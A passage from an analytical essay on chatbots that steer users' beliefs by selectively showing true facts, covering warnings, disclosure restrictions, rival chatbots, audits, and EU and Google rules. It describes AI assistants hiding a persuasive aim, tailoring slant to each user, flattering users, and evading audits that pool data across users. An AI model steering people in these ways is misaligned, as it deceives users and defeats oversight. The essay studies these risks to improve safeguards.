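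Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder partisan warning reduced this drop by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger one. Warned participants wrote and argued more. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards, unlike the participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

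If the chatbot persists, distrusting all its facts equally only delays the user's false belief. Suppose a warning makes the trusting user treat every fact as half as strong as it looks. She still sees more opposing facts than supporting ones, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after about 80 rounds instead of 40. The informed user did better because she discounted the opposing facts and gave the supporting ones extra weight. To help users do this, a warning would have to explain what the chatbot tends to leave out. All three chatbot experiments covered only a single conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may stop paying attention to a disclosure they see every day.

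### Restricting what the chatbot may select

The alternative is to leave the user's assumptions alone and make them true. In the selective-facts example, 60% of the facts support the true claim, and each fact moves the trusting user's log-odds by 0.405 in one direction or the other. If the chatbot must show one of its two facts at random, her average change per round is

0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 ≈ +0.08

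If it must show both, the change is twice as large. Here is how a trusting user does under these and some other rules:

| What the chatbot shows | Average change per round | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing fact whenever it has one | −0.11 | 99% sure of the falsehood after about 40 rounds |
| One of its two facts, at random | +0.08 | 99% sure of the truth after about 57 rounds |
| Both facts | +0.16 | 99% sure of the truth after about 28 rounds |
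| Always one supporting and one opposing fact | 0 | Still at 50% |
| Both facts from the less favorable of two pairs | −0.13 | 99% sure of the falsehood after about 34 rounds |

Under the random rule and the show-both rule, the limits for a rational receiver apply to the user again, and her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is about 0.8%. The chatbot can break the rule in up to 59% of all rounds before her beliefs start to drift toward the falsehood, provided it shows both facts in most of the rounds where it follows the rule.

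The last two rows show how such a rule can fail. Requiring strict balance hides the fact that the evidence favors one side. Requiring the chatbot to show everything in the pair it picks doesn't protect the user if the chatbot can keep looking until it finds a pair that helps it steer her. It then steers her faster than the original chatbot did.

Restrictions can even make a manipulative sender choose to reveal more, the possibility that UK AISI raised. Suppose the judge accepts only investigations that always find the truth. The prosecutor must then run one of those or not investigate at all. He investigates, because he prefers 300 convictions to none, and the judge gets all 1,000 verdicts right instead of 700. The restriction fails if 60% of defendants are guilty, because the judge would then convict everyone without an investigation, so the prosecutor prefers not to run one.

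Applying any of this to ordinary chatbot answers is hard, because an answer about a tax doesn't come in countable facts. Some partial versions seem feasible:

- A chatbot that searches for evidence could have to report totals, such as "6 of the 20 trials I found were favorable", with a log of every search so that an auditor can check for discarded ones.
- A model with no information about the user could list the main considerations, and a second model with her history could explain them without dropping any. This would block tailored omissions and some sycophancy, but not a slant that everyone gets.
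- A checker could compare the answer with answers from other models and flag what is missing, though it would miss whatever they all leave out.

None of these safeguards controls emphasis, order or tone. A true summary can influence people even when nobody intends it to. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions, even though the facts were accurate and the questions were neutral.

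### Asking a second source

The standard model has one sender. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that whether adding senders leads to more disclosure depends on what each sender can reveal.

The defendants could also have a lawyer who wants acquittals and can order tests. The prosecutor's best investigation flags 600 defendants, half of them guilty. The lawyer can respond with a test that proves the guilt of 10 of them. Of the remaining 590, 290 are guilty, or 49%, so the judge acquits all 590. The prosecutor would then want to add a test of his own, and so on. The only result that neither side wants to change is one where the judge learns the whole truth and convicts the 300 who are guilty.

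Competition between senders can protect a user because a sender can add information but can't take back what a rival has revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that if every sender can add any further evidence to what the others disclose, rivals never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded. If some senders can't do this, like a lawyer without access to the lab, competition may not help the user and may even reduce disclosure.

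Competition also doesn't help when the rivals have the same goal. A second prosecutor would add no tests, because more information could only reduce the number of convictions. The same is true of two chatbots whose operators both earn money from supplement sales, and roughly true of two chatbots that have both learned to please the user.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's receiver is rational and understands everyone's strategy, but opposed sources can also help a trusting user. Suppose she also talks to a second chatbot that shows her a supporting fact whenever it has one. Because the claim is true, the second chatbot finds a supporting fact in 84% of rounds, while the first finds an opposing fact in only 64%. If she splits her rounds equally between them, she moves toward the truth as fast as she would with a single chatbot that showed her one of its two facts at random each round. The second chatbot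 needs about 30% of the rounds to keep her from drifting toward the falsehood.

In practice, people have to find a competing source themselves. A user could paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask what it left out, which at least lets the second source respond to the first. She should probably not mention which side she is on, since the second chatbot may simply agree with her. If both chatbots draw on the same press release, she may count one piece of evidence twice and be worse off than before.

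### What audits can catch

Auditors estimate the disclosure rule from outside, so users don't have to. Their basic method is to send the same prompts many times while changing one thing. Sending them every day would reveal an overnight change like the one to Grok. Swapping the names of two parties can reveal a political slant, and comparing several companies' chatbots can show which one is unusual.

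In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to rate 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. The models were told either nothing about the user or that the user was left-wing or right-wing. All 21 shifted toward the stated ideology. Most leaned left when told nothing and leaned right for right-wing users. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models, so an audit that left out the user would have missed most of the variation in the answers. However, the test used a one-line user description and ratings on a five-point scale, conditions very different from months of chat.

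An auditor can detect steering much sooner than the user can because she has access to the evidence that the chatbot didn't show. A trusting user would need roughly 600 facts to notice that something was wrong. By the same standard, an auditor would need about 16 facts if she knew that 40% of all the facts oppose the claim, compared with 64% of those the chatbot shows.

Even 16 may be too many if the steering depends on one person's history. In the covert group of the universal basic income (UBI) experiment, UBI came up in an average of only two or three conversations per person over eight weeks. The auditor can pool data from many users, but that group's assistant argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, so the slant could largely cancel out in a simple average. The auditor would need to know each person's starting view to detect it.

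Inventing test users doesn't solve the problem either. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a million different profiles, and a real chat history contains far more than twenty. The auditor also has to distinguish steering from ordinary helpfulness, since a vegetarian and a meat eater should get different recipes.

Replaying real conversations looks more promising. Users could donate their histories, and the auditor could send the same question with and without each history and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they replayed participants' chats with the hidden instruction switched on. An outside auditor would need the company's cooperation as well as the users' consent. A user can try a crude version by turning memory off and asking again, but one pair of answers will rarely show whether memory made a difference, because a chatbot's replies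 vary anyway.

### What the law and company rules cover

Rules with penalties could supply the commitment that chatbots lack. The most direct is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

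The Act can cover slow influence, because its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. Article 5 doesn't require a false statement, so a hidden plan to withhold facts might count as a deceptive technique. Impairment and significant harm are harder conditions to meet. The assistant in the UBI experiment hid its aim for eight weeks, but a slightly different opinion about UBI is hardly a significant harm, and many people whose opinions change never make a decision based on the new one. Akbulut and colleagues object that a definition based mainly on outcomes is awkward to use in testing before release, when a developer can observe what a model does but not what happens to its users.

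Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence suggests that this doesn't reduce persuasion. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name the sponsor and, where they use personal data, explain how they targeted the ad. They also want chatbot disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since an operator could otherwise misreport its chatbot's purpose.

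The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the problem more directly. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the only one xAI signed, applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The definition covers persuasion as well as deception, and specifically mentions influence over many turns of conversation that people can't reasonably detect, so it plainly includes slow steering with true statements. But it concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and the chapter requires companies to assess and reduce the risk without giving individual users grounds for a complaint.

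Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. In the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations by interacting with them, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on this threshold, including tests by outsiders.

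The wording of Google's threshold allows for repeated conversations and doesn't require falsehoods, but Google calls the threshold exploratory and can change it at any time. The word "severe" also excludes most of the effects that experiments have measured. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit the model's abilities, so a chatbot that learned from user ratings to flatter people might not qualify. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff, although xAI blamed Grok's outburst on an unauthorized change to the chatbot's system prompt.
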